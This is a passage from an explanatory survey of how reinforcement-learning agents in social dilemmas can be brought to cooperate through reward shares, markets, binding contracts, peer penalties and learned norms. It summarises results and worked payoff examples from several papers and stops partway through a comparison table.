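DRIVE agents can also send false numbers. A defector that reports a reward of −3 instead of 0 receives a reply of zero and keeps its gain. A neighbour can also lie in its reply. If two agents cooperate and one claims an average of −11 instead of −1, it replies with −10, and the honest agent ends up with −11. MATE limits this kind of damage, since a false reply can only turn +*x* into −*x*. MATE agents also reveal less, because a token shows only that its sender is satisfied, while DRIVE agents disclose their latest rewards and, through their replies, their averages. Altmann and colleagues list false replies as a weakness of DRIVE and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

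## Can agents trade shares in each other's rewards or bind themselves by contract?

Under MATE and DRIVE, a defector can escape its penalty by not sending a request, because nothing commits it to the exchange. Agents could instead bind themselves to terms beforehand, either by holding shares in each other's rewards or by accepting a contract that fixes payments for particular actions.

### How a reward share changes the Prisoner's Dilemma

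A reward share is a fraction of one agent's future reward that another agent holds. Suppose each player in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma holds a fraction *s* of the other's payoff and keeps 1 − *s* of its own. When both make the same choice, their payoffs are equal and the swap changes nothing. When only one cooperates, the cooperator keeps 1 − *s* of its −3 payoff and the defector receives the rest.

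| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3 + 3*s*, −3*s* |
| **Defect** | −3*s*, −3 + 3*s* | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator if −1 > −3*s*, and against a defector if −3 + 3*s* > −2. Both conditions hold when *s* is above one third. Defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its co-player's by 2. The agent keeps 1 − *s* of the gain and bears *s* of the loss, so defecting changes its total by 1 − 3*s*, which is negative when *s* is above one third.

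A contract that made a lone defector pay its co-player 3*s* would produce the same table. But the contract requires someone to see who defected, while the share requires only that the rewards be visible. The threshold for the share also stays at one third if every payoff doubles, whereas the contract's fine would have to double, as MATE's token would.

### Buying and selling during the game

In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) let agents arrange reward transfers while they play. At every step, each agent picks an ordinary action and may also make an offer to a co-player. A fixed rule matches the offers and moves reward between the agents before they learn from it.

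In their unconditional shareholder market, when one agent asks to buy and another offers to sell, the buyer acquires a share and from then on receives a fixed dividend from the seller's return, whatever either of them does. In their conditional action market, an agent names an action it wants a co-player to take and owes the co-player a fixed price if the co-player takes that action in the same step.

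Schmid and colleagues tested the action market with pairs of Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Across 1,000 runs, the pairs reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps, but only with a price of −1.9. A positive price probably fails because, as with gifts, an agent does better in any single step by offering nothing.

With a negative price, the agent that takes the named action pays the agent that named it, so naming defection fines defectors. But an agent could also name cooperation and collect 1.9 from a cooperator, so the price does not make cooperation dominant. The learners settled on cooperation for some other reason, perhaps the order in which they learned to name actions.

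The markets also helped in two larger games with up to 16 agents. In Refinery, some agents can either consume a raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it, and only the other agents can consume the refined resource, for a reward of 5. A refiner gains by refining if it holds even half a percent of the consumer's return. In Smartfactory, agents compete for machines that stay blocked for eight steps after each use.

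In both games, one of the two markets always produced the highest total reward. The action market worked poorly with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, and Schmid and colleagues attribute this to the number of choices the market adds. With five ordinary actions and 16 agents, an agent in that market would have 380 combinations to choose from. In the shareholder market, higher dividends gave more reward to agents with low-priority tasks but reduced the total reward.

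### Trading shares, and why a fair price is hard to find

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents decide how much of each other's reward to hold. They compared five arrangements in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Arrangement | What two agents learned | Total reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| No shares | Defection | −4 |
| Rewards always split equally | Cooperation | −2 |
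| Rewards split in a step only if both choose to share | Defection | −4 |
| Agents swap shares in blocks of 50% | Cooperation, after first drifting towards defection | −2 |
| Agents swap shares in blocks of 10% | Cooperation, holding about 60% of each other's reward | −2 |

When sharing was optional at each step, an agent could stop sharing in the same step it defected. Kölle and colleagues call defecting without sharing the dominant choice, which is true except against a co-player that defects and still shares. In that case, cooperating and sharing yields −1.5, while defecting without sharing yields −2. In the two versions with trading, shares stayed in place until both agents agreed to swap them back. An agent that defected therefore still bore part of the harm it caused, which probably explains why trading worked and optional sharing did not.

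They also tested shares in Cleanup. Before each episode, two agents each proposed how much of their own reward to keep, and the higher proposal applied to both. One agent learned to clean and the other to collect apples, but it is unclear whether their joint reward of about 11 was stable. With three agents, one learned to clean when shares were available, and none did otherwise.

Kölle and colleagues think the hardest problem is finding both a fair price and a series of trades that leads to a useful allocation. Their agents swapped equal shares, which is fair in a symmetric game but may not be in Cleanup. A cleaner that collects no apples has no reward of its own, so a harvester that swaps half of its reward for half of the cleaner's appears to get nothing. The swap is worthwhile for the harvester only if it makes the other agent clean more, and the harvester can't observe that until after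 the trade.

The price also depends on features of the rewards that don't affect the dilemma. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, no payoff is above zero, so a share can only lower its holder's reward. Adding 10 to every payoff would leave the threshold at one third but make each share valuable.

Small trades may change nothing, so agents may struggle to learn to trade. If agents swap 10% at a time, the first three swaps leave each with less than a third of the other's reward, so defection stays dominant and each agent still gets −2. Cooperation becomes worthwhile only after the fourth. A learner that judges each trade by the reward that follows has no reason to make the first three. Kölle and colleagues suggest a broker that sets prices and matches orders, but they did not test one.

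### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

If agents could agree on shares once, before the game, they would not need a path of trades. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) showed how to compute the smallest such agreement. They consider a dilemma resolved when the choices with the highest total reward are dominant for every agent. The calculation works as follows:

1. For each agent, and for every combination of the others' choices, work out how everyone's reward changes if that agent switches from cooperating to defecting.
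2. Multiply each change by the fraction of that reward the agent would hold under the agreement. The sum must not be positive, or the agent would gain by defecting.
3. Require each agent's reward to be fully allocated, with no negative fractions.
4. Among all agreements that meet these conditions, choose the one in which the agent that keeps the least of its own reward keeps as much as possible.

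Every condition is linear in the fractions, so standard linear-programming software can find the answer. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is (1 − *s*) − 2*s* ≤ 0, which again gives a minimum of one third. At exactly one third, an agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so in practice it must give up slightly more.

Willis and colleagues applied this to three standard games with slightly different payoffs. The table lists one agent's payoff in each outcome.

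| Game | Both cooperate | Only this agent cooperates | Only this agent defects | Both defect | Share each must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

In larger groups, the answer depends on who benefits from each agent's cooperation. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and adds 2 to others' rewards, as in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. The formulas from Willis and colleagues then give the following shares.

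| Number of agents | Share to give if everyone else benefits equally | Share to give if only one neighbour benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 33% |

When an agent's cooperation benefits many others, each of them gains little from it and has little to offer in return, so all agents have to share almost all of their rewards. When each agent depends on a single neighbour, it can give its whole share to that neighbour. Splitting the share equally among the group would require agents to give up as much as in the middle column.

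The method's computing time roughly triples with each additional agent and reached 86 seconds for 17 agents. The method works best when total reward is highest with everyone cooperating. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game in which total reward is highest when exactly two cooperate. The players had to agree beforehand on who would defect, and even then each could keep only 3/11 of its reward. Cleanup has a similar structure, since a group does best when some agents clean and others harvest.

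An agent may also have reason to refuse an agreement. In Chicken, an agent that thinks its co-player will cooperate anyway expects 4 from defecting and only 3 under the agreement.

### Why binding promises can fail

Knowing which agreement would work does not guarantee that selfish agents will offer it. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation became the dominant strategy when each agent promised to pay the other more than 1 for cooperating, provided that both kept their promises. Even if a court enforced every promise, the agents would still have to choose what to promise.

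Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied this choice in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. In their model, the players first simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each combination of actions. The promises are binding and public, and nobody can veto them. The players then choose their actions. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that players do not always reach the highest total payoff, even with complete information and no cost of making promises. The 2005 journal version, which has the same title, retains this conclusion.

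Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about contributing to a public good:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay 2 for the other's cooperation, neither can gain by defecting, and both can end with 2. But the row player has a better option. While the column player's promise of 2 stands, the row player can promise to pay 1.1 for every act of cooperation, including its own. The game then becomes:

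| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row player defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is now dominant for the row player, because what it pays when it cooperates cancels much of what the column player offered. With the row player defecting, the column player does best by cooperating, which gives it 0.1 instead of 0. The row player gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

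No other pair of promises avoids this problem. A player can always cancel its co-player's promises by promising the same amounts back, and then add a promise of its own. Either player can secure almost 3 by defecting and paying the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. A stable outcome would have to give each player at least 3, but the highest possible total is 4. Jackson and Wilkie find that the only equilibria in this example are inefficient and involve choosing promises at random.

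This argument depends on the payoffs. The row player gains because exploiting a cooperator yields 2 more than mutual cooperation, while persuading the other player to cooperate alone takes a payment of only slightly more than 1. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, both amounts are 1, so an agent that defects and pays its co-player slightly more than 1 ends up with slightly less than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Binding promises can therefore secure cooperation in some Prisoner's Dilemmas but not all.

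Promises can also prevent a good outcome that was possible without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a version of Chicken in which the best total is 3, reached when the first player swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. The first player can promise to pay 20 if it swerves while the other goes straight. It would then lose so much by swerving that it will certainly go straight, so the second player swerves. The first player gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the 20, but the total falls to 2.

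### Requiring consent, or building up slowly

Jackson and Wilkie assume that a player accepts whatever the other promises. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, found that whether the right to refuse payments restores cooperation depends on what a player can respond to by refusing.

Suppose first that players announce which payments they will accept at the same time as they announce their promises. In Jackson and Wilkie's game, the row player can then refuse all payments and promise to pay the column player 1.5 if the row player defects while the column player cooperates. That outcome gives the row player 2.5 and the column player 0.5, so the row player still prefers it to mutual cooperation.

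Now suppose each player can make its acceptance depend on what the other promised. Each can promise to pay the other 2 if it alone defects, and can accept payments only if the other made exactly this promise. If the row player tries a different promise, the column player refuses it, but the column player's promise still stands. If the row player refuses that payment, the game returns to its original form and both defect for 0. If it accepts the payment, it cooperates while the column player defects, and gets −1 + 2 = 1. Both results are worse than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by changing its terms. Yamada proved that such conditional acceptance can support the highest total payoff in any two-player game that has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, provided that neither is worse off than in that equilibrium. For larger groups, the proof uses contracts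 in which the payments themselves also depend on everyone's acceptance, and Yamada leaves open whether simpler contracts would be enough.

Geffner and colleagues reach almost the same outcomes without letting anyone cancel a promise, which they consider unrealistic when promises are binding. Their players make promises over several rounds, and in each round, each player can add at most a small fixed amount per outcome. The next round takes place only if everyone votes to continue. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

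In one example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 0 each. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. If they choose differently, both get −2. In the equilibrium that Geffner and colleagues construct, the first player promises in each of six rounds to transfer 1 more to the second if both choose B. These promises change the payoffs for that outcome to 4 and 3, and both players choose B. If either player deviates during these rounds, the other votes to stop and both choose A. The promises in a single round are too small to make choosing A unstable, so the threat of returning to 0 each remains credible.

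They proved that, apart from certain degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the best total that leaves every player better off than some equilibrium of the original game. The proof shows that such behaviour is stable once the players expect it, but not that they would find it on their own. The players also still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split.

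### Contracts between reinforcement learners

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents contracts that fix actions instead of payments. In their game, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or discards it. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1. If everyone discards, each gets a third. Two players that exchange chips can win together and get half each, but each has an incentive to take a chip and give none back.

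Independent learners soon learned to discard their chips every time. Hughes and colleagues then let agents offer contracts at every step. An offer names a partner, an action for the partner and an action in return. If two agents make matching offers, the environment blocks all their actions except the agreed ones. Two agents with this ability consistently won together against a third agent without it. When all three had it, they competed to sign contracts, and agents that signed more collected more chips. Because the prize is fixed, any gain for an alliance was a loss for the player left out.

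In a second version, agents had six steps to carry out the promised action and lost 1 if they failed. This was harder to learn because agents act almost at random early in training and break most contracts, so they learn not to sign any before they learn to keep them. Hughes and colleagues solved this by making agents offer random contracts at least half of the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard, and later contracts to exchange chips. They exchanged fewer chips than in the binding version, probably because they sometimes broke their contracts.

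An agent will accept a contract that fixes its actions only if it benefits from those actions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) points out that no agent would accept such a contract to clean the river in Cleanup. The paper instead uses contracts that transfer reward and leave agents free to take any action. One agent proposes a rule that sets the transfers based on the state and everyone's actions, and the rule takes effect only if all the others accept.

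In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require a defector to pay its co-player 1.5. This has the same effect as each agent holding half of the other's reward, and it makes cooperation dominant. If either agent refuses the contract, both defect and get −2, so both gain by accepting.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for games in which all agents see the full state. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that does not rely on empty threats, gives the highest possible total reward. Each of the other agents accepts any contract that leaves it no worse off than refusing. The proposer can keep everything above that level, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

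The proof therefore also implies an unequal split. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can add a signing fee of almost 1. The co-player would still accept, since it ends with slightly more than −2, and the proposer gets slightly less than 0. The result requires that only one agent make proposals. If several can propose, an agent may use its own contract to improve its position before another agent makes an offer, and total reward can fall. This resembles the competition between promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Designers could limit the payments to make the outcome fairer, but this may reduce the total.

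### Learning which contract to propose

Christoffersen and colleagues tested learned contracts with two, four and eight agents. In each game, they fixed the form of the contract and let the agents choose one number:

| Game | What the contract pays for | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | An agent that takes an apple with fewer than four others nearby pays the rest of the group | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes | 0 to 0.2 |
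| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars for staying behind it, and cars pay for being ahead | 0 to 100 per unit of distance |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The proposer has to know how the others will behave under a contract to judge it, but early in training they have not yet learned to respond to it. A good contract can therefore look useless, and the proposer stops offering it.

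Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), the training method they propose, separates the two tasks. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts and learn how to act under each. The method then freezes this behaviour, and the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

MOCA agents earned more total reward than selfish learners and agents with a gifting action in nearly every game. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish learners did best because two agents rarely compete for the same apples. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA agents also did at least as well as a central learner that controlled everyone, and often better, probably because the central learner has to search through all combinations of actions. In a public goods game with many agents, ordinary contract learning did better than MOCA.

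These results show that agents can learn how much a contract should pay once someone has decided what it should pay for. The researchers already knew that picking apples in sparse areas and leaving waste in the river caused the harm. Christoffersen and colleagues say that learning which features of a state belong in a contract is an open problem.

### What someone has to observe and enforce

Each arrangement depends on information and on some power over the agents.

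| Arrangement | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shares | Each agent's reward | The transfers, and the ban on withdrawing alone |
| Action market | Actions and offers | Payment of the price |
| Binding promises | Promises and actions | Payment, for instance through a court |
| Contracts that fix actions | Matching offers | Control over what agents can do, or a penalty for breaking the contract |
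| Contracts that transfer reward | The state and everyone's actions, or later states that reveal who deviated | Payment according to the rule |

Reward shares need the least information about behaviour, but an agent that can hide part of its reward can keep that part. Contracts on actions avoid this problem but fail if the harmful action goes unseen. All the payment schemes also need a reward that agents can transfer and that is worth the same to each of them.

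In the experiments, the environment enforces the contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot break a contract, because it changes the reward itself. For enforcement outside a simulation, Willis and colleagues list legal contracts, smart contracts (programs that run automatically once set conditions are met) and program games, in which agents submit programs that can inspect one another before they act.

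Even a perfectly enforced debt may go unpaid if the debtor has nothing. In Schmid and colleagues' markets, an agent normally pays only after it has earned a positive reward, and some debts are still unpaid when the episode ends. Under this rule, agents could never pay in a Prisoner's Dilemma where no payoff is above zero, so Schmid and colleagues include an option that lets agents go into debt.

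## What do penalties add, and who pays to enforce cooperation?

In the contract experiments, the environment handled enforcement and deducted no reward for it. Agents that enforce cooperation themselves usually give up some of their own reward each time they reward or penalize another agent, and the total they give up depends on whether they use rewards or penalties.

### When rewards and penalties have to be paid

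An agent that rewards cooperators pays most when everyone cooperates. An agent that punishes defectors pays nothing in that case, and pays most when nobody else cooperates. Nguyen and colleagues put this into equations for a large population in which a fraction *y* of agents defects. Let $\Pi_C$ be the average payoff of an agent that cooperates but does no enforcing. Punishers and rewarders also cooperate, and they earn

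$$\Pi_P = \Pi_C - \varepsilon_P\, y, \qquad \Pi_R = \Pi_C - \varepsilon_R\,(1-y)$$

where $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_R$ are what one penalty and one reward cost the giver.

The same logic applies to a group of ten in which every agent can respond to all nine others. Suppose each reward or penalty lowers the giver's own payoff by 0.5, and all cooperators enforce in the same way.

| Cooperators in the group | Each rewarder pays | Each punisher pays | All rewarders together | All punishers together |
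|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Punishing starts to take fewer resources than rewarding once six agents cooperate, so agents can save resources by using rewards to start cooperation and penalties to maintain it.

The zero in the bottom row holds only if no agent ever defects by accident, but learning agents keep taking some random actions. If each agent defects by accident in 5% of rounds, a punisher spends about 0.23 per round, still far less than the roughly 4.3 a rewarder spends in the same group. However, a reinforcement learner discovers a fine only by receiving it, so some agent has to spend payoff on early fines before the threat can work.

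### Second-order free riding

In both equations, the enforcer earns less than an agent that cooperates and leaves enforcement to others. Such an agent is a second-order free rider, because it benefits from enforcement without giving up any reward to provide it. In experiments, people pay to punish free riders, but a selfish learner has no reason to.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, calculated what happens when ten learning agents face this choice. An agent can pay 1 to add 3 to a public good, which all participants share equally. It can also take its share without contributing, or stay out for a fixed payoff of 1. Finally, it can contribute and also pay 0.35 to fine each defector 2. For a policy-gradient learner *i*, the pull towards punishing minus the pull towards only contributing is

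$$-k \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_{j,D}$$

where *k* is the cost of a fine, 0.35, and $\theta_{j,D}$ is the probability that agent *j* defects. If the nine others each defect 20% of the time, punishing costs the agent 0.63 per round. The expression is negative whenever anyone might defect, so agents drift from punishing to merely contributing. The fines then disappear and defection pays again. In Dong and colleagues' calculation, cooperation collapsed from every starting population.

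Punishers lose less from punishing as defection becomes rare, so they disappear slowly in a cooperative population. In Nguyen and colleagues' equations, rewarders are instead at their greatest disadvantage when everyone cooperates.

One remedy is to fine agents that contribute but do not punish. When Dong and colleagues added this option at the same price, populations in which most agents already punished stayed cooperative, an outcome found in one of their three simulated runs. But as Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, somebody then has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Agents can avoid this regress by paying into a common fund for fines before the game starts, which makes anyone who has not paid easy to identify, but such a fund is already a step towards a central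 authority.

An agent that gives up reward to punish defectors may also recover it by earning a good reputation, which can attract better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation more effectively when agents also had reputations and could choose partners. Punishing agents for what they did to others eventually led to more cooperation, but punishing only one's own partner gave the population a significantly higher total reward. However, agents that compete for partners may punish cooperators to damage their reputations.

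### Copying the incentives of similar agents

Dong and colleagues' own remedy is homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. They have agents that behave alike in the game learn to give similar incentives. Contributors and punishers both contribute, so the method pushes them towards whichever of the two types is more common. When nearly all agents are punishers, this push outweighs the payoff they lose by fining, and cooperation becomes stable. More starting populations reached stable cooperation this way than when punishers also fined non-punishers.

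Homophily favours whatever the majority does, so it can preserve enforcement but cannot start it. If most contributors don't punish, it discourages punishment.

Dong and colleagues gave each agent in their grid worlds one function for choosing moves and another for choosing whether to reward, penalize or ignore each co-player. LIO, Yang and colleagues' method, also uses separate functions, but it trains the incentive function by its effect on co-players' policies, whereas Dong and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning. In Dong and colleagues' setup, giving an incentive reduces the giver's own reward by a tenth of the incentive's size. Their training code groups agents by what they contribute or consume, then pushes agents in the same group towards giving the same incentives.

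In Cleanup with five agents, some harvesters learned to reward cleaners after about 2 million steps, while others collected apples without rewarding anyone. The group's return oscillated until about 3.3 million steps. By 3.9 million, three agents were harvesting and rewarding the two that cleaned. Without the similarity term, the method did worse than every baseline in Cleanup with five and ten agents. LIO learned to cooperate in groups of three but did less well in larger groups.

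Agents in these experiments cannot drop the similarity term, because it is part of how they learn. An agent that could drop it would keep the reward it gives up to provide incentives, so the method solves second-order free riding only in groups where every agent's designer adopts it. Designers also have to decide which behaviour counts as similar.

### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Fines can also compensate the agent that enforces cooperation. In Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, each agent picks a move and may also name a move to penalize. If its partner makes that move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. This works like the action market with a negative price, and the transfer leaves the agents' total reward unchanged.

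Schmid and colleagues used Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.5 for being exploited. With a fine of 2, pairs reached mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds. If both agents name defection as the action to be fined, exploiting a cooperator yields 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, less than the 1 from mutual cooperation.

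They then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game, with agents paired at random for fines in each round. Cooperation was low and unstable without fines, but with fines more than 90% of agents cooperated. The fines ranged from 20 to 300, although an agent saves less than 1 by not contributing.

An agent that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to penalize whatever its partner is likely to do, including cooperating. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents learned to cooperate and penalize defection. About ten cooperated and penalized cooperation, and about four defected and penalized cooperation. Because few partners defect in this population, an agent that penalizes defection collects about 10 per round on average, whereas it would collect about 150 by penalizing cooperation.

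Most agents were therefore not making their best choice. In their analysis of the two-player game, Schmid and colleagues also found cycles between strategies and no stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning settled because agents explored less over time. Agents that kept exploring might have discovered that penalizing cooperators earns a higher reward.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that agents using a version of this method earned less than ordinary independent learners in three of four grid-world games. They attribute this to the reward for punishing, which drew agents away from the game itself.

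An outside institution can pay enforcers instead. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, if punishers receive a subsidy $\theta_P$ and ordinary cooperators receive $\theta_C$, the punisher's payoff relative to the ordinary cooperator's becomes

$$\Pi_P - \Pi_C = -\varepsilon_P\, y + (\theta_P - \theta_C)$$

Paying both the same amount therefore leaves the second-order free rider just as far ahead. This matches simulations with 10,000 agents on a grid, where subsidizing only ordinary cooperators did no better than no subsidy. Subsidizing punishers, or both punishers and rewarders, raised cooperation the most. When the institution fined punishers instead, cooperation almost vanished.

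### Learning whom to punish from public sanctions

The methods so far mostly assume that agents know what deserves a penalty. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn this from one another. Whenever one agent had a chance to hit another with a punishing beam, all agents received a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train a classifier network to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees.

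Agents then received a bonus for punishing when their classifier predicted that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it did not. Not punishing earned nothing in either case. The bonus is a training signal that doesn't reduce any other agent's reward, and it gives each agent an individual incentive to enforce.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games in which agents must both work and agree on what to work on. In one, sixteen agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. The other is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. Agents change colour according to their recent work, so others can spot free riders. A first hit from another agent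 freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and subtracts 10 from its reward.

In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners. Their agents hit each other about as often in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. In the berry game, they became more likely to hit agents that planted nothing or planted a colour other than the dominant one.

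Some groups settled on blue berries, which are no agent's first choice. The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training, so an early accident can establish a bad norm as firmly as a good one.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because returns rose quickly and then fell when it kept learning. They suggest that agents may still have been punishing cooperators by accident, which would have trained the classifier incorrectly. Or the classifier may have lost the ability to recognize offences once agents stopped committing them, much as LIO's incentive function stopped distinguishing cleaning from missing. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves still beat ordinary learners but did less well than agents with public records.

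The bonus can also mislead agents. When Tang and colleagues tried this method in Coin, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Two agents that punish everything can train their classifiers to label all punishment as approved, so every punishment earns the bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues' larger groups did not have this problem.

### How a pointless rule can help

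If agents learn to enforce rules only through practice, extra rules might help them learn. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a foraging game with eight players per episode. Each berry is worth 4, but one of the 24 types is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every later berry is worth only 1 to it, and the delay makes the cause hard to learn.

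Agents could fire a punishing beam that reduced the user's reward by 20 and the target's by 35. One condition had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry made the agent appear in a different colour to others, and an agent that punished a marked agent received a reward of 35, for a net gain of 15. A further condition added a rule against eating one harmless berry, with the same mark and the same reward for punishing.

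Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With a rule against eating it, they first got better at punishing marked agents and only then began to avoid the berry. Agents that also had a pointless rule broke more rules early on but ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many types were forbidden. They also punished more accurately. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing unmarked agents, while groups with both rules did not.

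Köster and colleagues interpret the pointless rule as extra practice that gave agents more chances to learn how to punish and what happens to offenders. Punishing a marked agent lowers the group's total reward by 20, since the 35 that the marked agent loses goes to the punisher, while punishing an unmarked agent lowers it by 55. A poisoned agent loses 3 per berry, so one correct punishment lowers the group's reward about as much as eating seven berries while poisoned.

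The extra, pointless rule raised the group's collective return, with these losses included, only in the middle of training. By the end, agents had learned the useful rule anyway and were still losing time and reward to the pointless one. The pointless rule also helped more when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

These experiments did not require agents to agree on a norm, because the environment decided which berries were forbidden and marked offenders. They also removed the second-order dilemma, because the environment gave agents a net reward for correct punishment.

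### Punishing only while it works

Punishers can also limit their own losses by giving up on agents that don't respond. Tang and colleagues built this into a rule, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC). Each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent most. The agent treats an action as defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than an even split across all actions would, and it fines worse actions more heavily. The probability of a fine starts at 1 and falls as the punisher records more periods in which its fines did not reduce defection.

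In a public goods game with five agents, a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to the contributor, so contributing costs 0.4. If the four others each fine a defector by δ, the learner's update towards contributing is proportional to

$$0.6 - 1 + 4\delta$$

Agents should therefore learn to contribute when the fine, δ, is above 0.1. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, they cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more, at every cost of punishing tested. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

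The expression omits the reward an agent loses by punishing because the agent loses it whether or not it contributes. APC avoids second-order free riding because its rule determines when an agent punishes, just as LASE's formula determines when an agent gives, and learning changes only what the agent does in the game. When Tang and colleagues let ordinary learners choose whether to punish, those agents did not learn to deter defection.

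APC had the best results in all four grid-world games, but backing off from punishment contributed little to them. In Coin, the collective return was 24.63 with backing off and 24.62 with the punishment probability fixed at 1, and the differences in the other games were similarly small. When all agents follow APC, they soon stop defecting, leaving little to punish. Backing off saved agents reward only when they faced scripted agents that never changed their behavior.

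### Counting the gains and losses

Nguyen and colleagues separate the payoff an enforcer gives up, ε, from the amount the target gains or loses, δ, because ε alone determines how far enforcers fall behind other cooperators, while δ directly affects the group's total payoff. A penalty lowers that total by δ + ε. A reward changes it by δ − ε, so it raises the total only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

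In the group of ten, with a cost of 0.5 and an effect of 1.5, the direct changes to the total per round are as follows.

| Cooperators, all enforcing | Effect of rewards on the total | Effect of penalties on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −18 |
| 4 | +12 | −48 |
| 7 | +42 | −42 |
| 10 | +90 | 0 |

The comparison changes if rewards are inefficient. If each reward were worth only 0.3 to the recipient, ten agents rewarding each other would lose 18 per round, while ten agents ready to punish would still lose nothing.

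This helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that punishment does most for cooperation and reward does most for total payoff. Defectors survived in every outcome of their grid simulations, so punishment kept lowering the payoffs of both punishers and defectors. These losses stop when the threat of punishment eliminates defection. The gains from cooperation can also make up for the losses from a penalty. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, turning a defector into a cooperator adds 1 per round to the pair's total, so two rounds of changed behaviour offset a fine that destroys 2.

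Studies of peer incentives should therefore report the extrinsic collective return net of all incentive costs:

$$W = \sum_i r_i^{\text{ext}} - C - L + G$$

*C* is what agents gave up to provide incentives, *L* is what penalized agents lost, and *G* is what recipients actually gained. In a zero-sum transfer, *C* and *G* cancel. When the enforcer keeps the fine, *L* and *G* cancel. A bonus that exists only in an agent's training signal adds nothing to *G*. If all incentives are only training signals, *C* and *L* are also zero, and the unadjusted collective return is the right measure. Nguyen and colleagues also subtract what an institution spends.

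The studies in this section count these items differently, so their returns are hard to compare.

| Study | What the reported return includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Schmid and colleagues, fines kept by the enforcer | All rewards; fines cancel out | Nothing |
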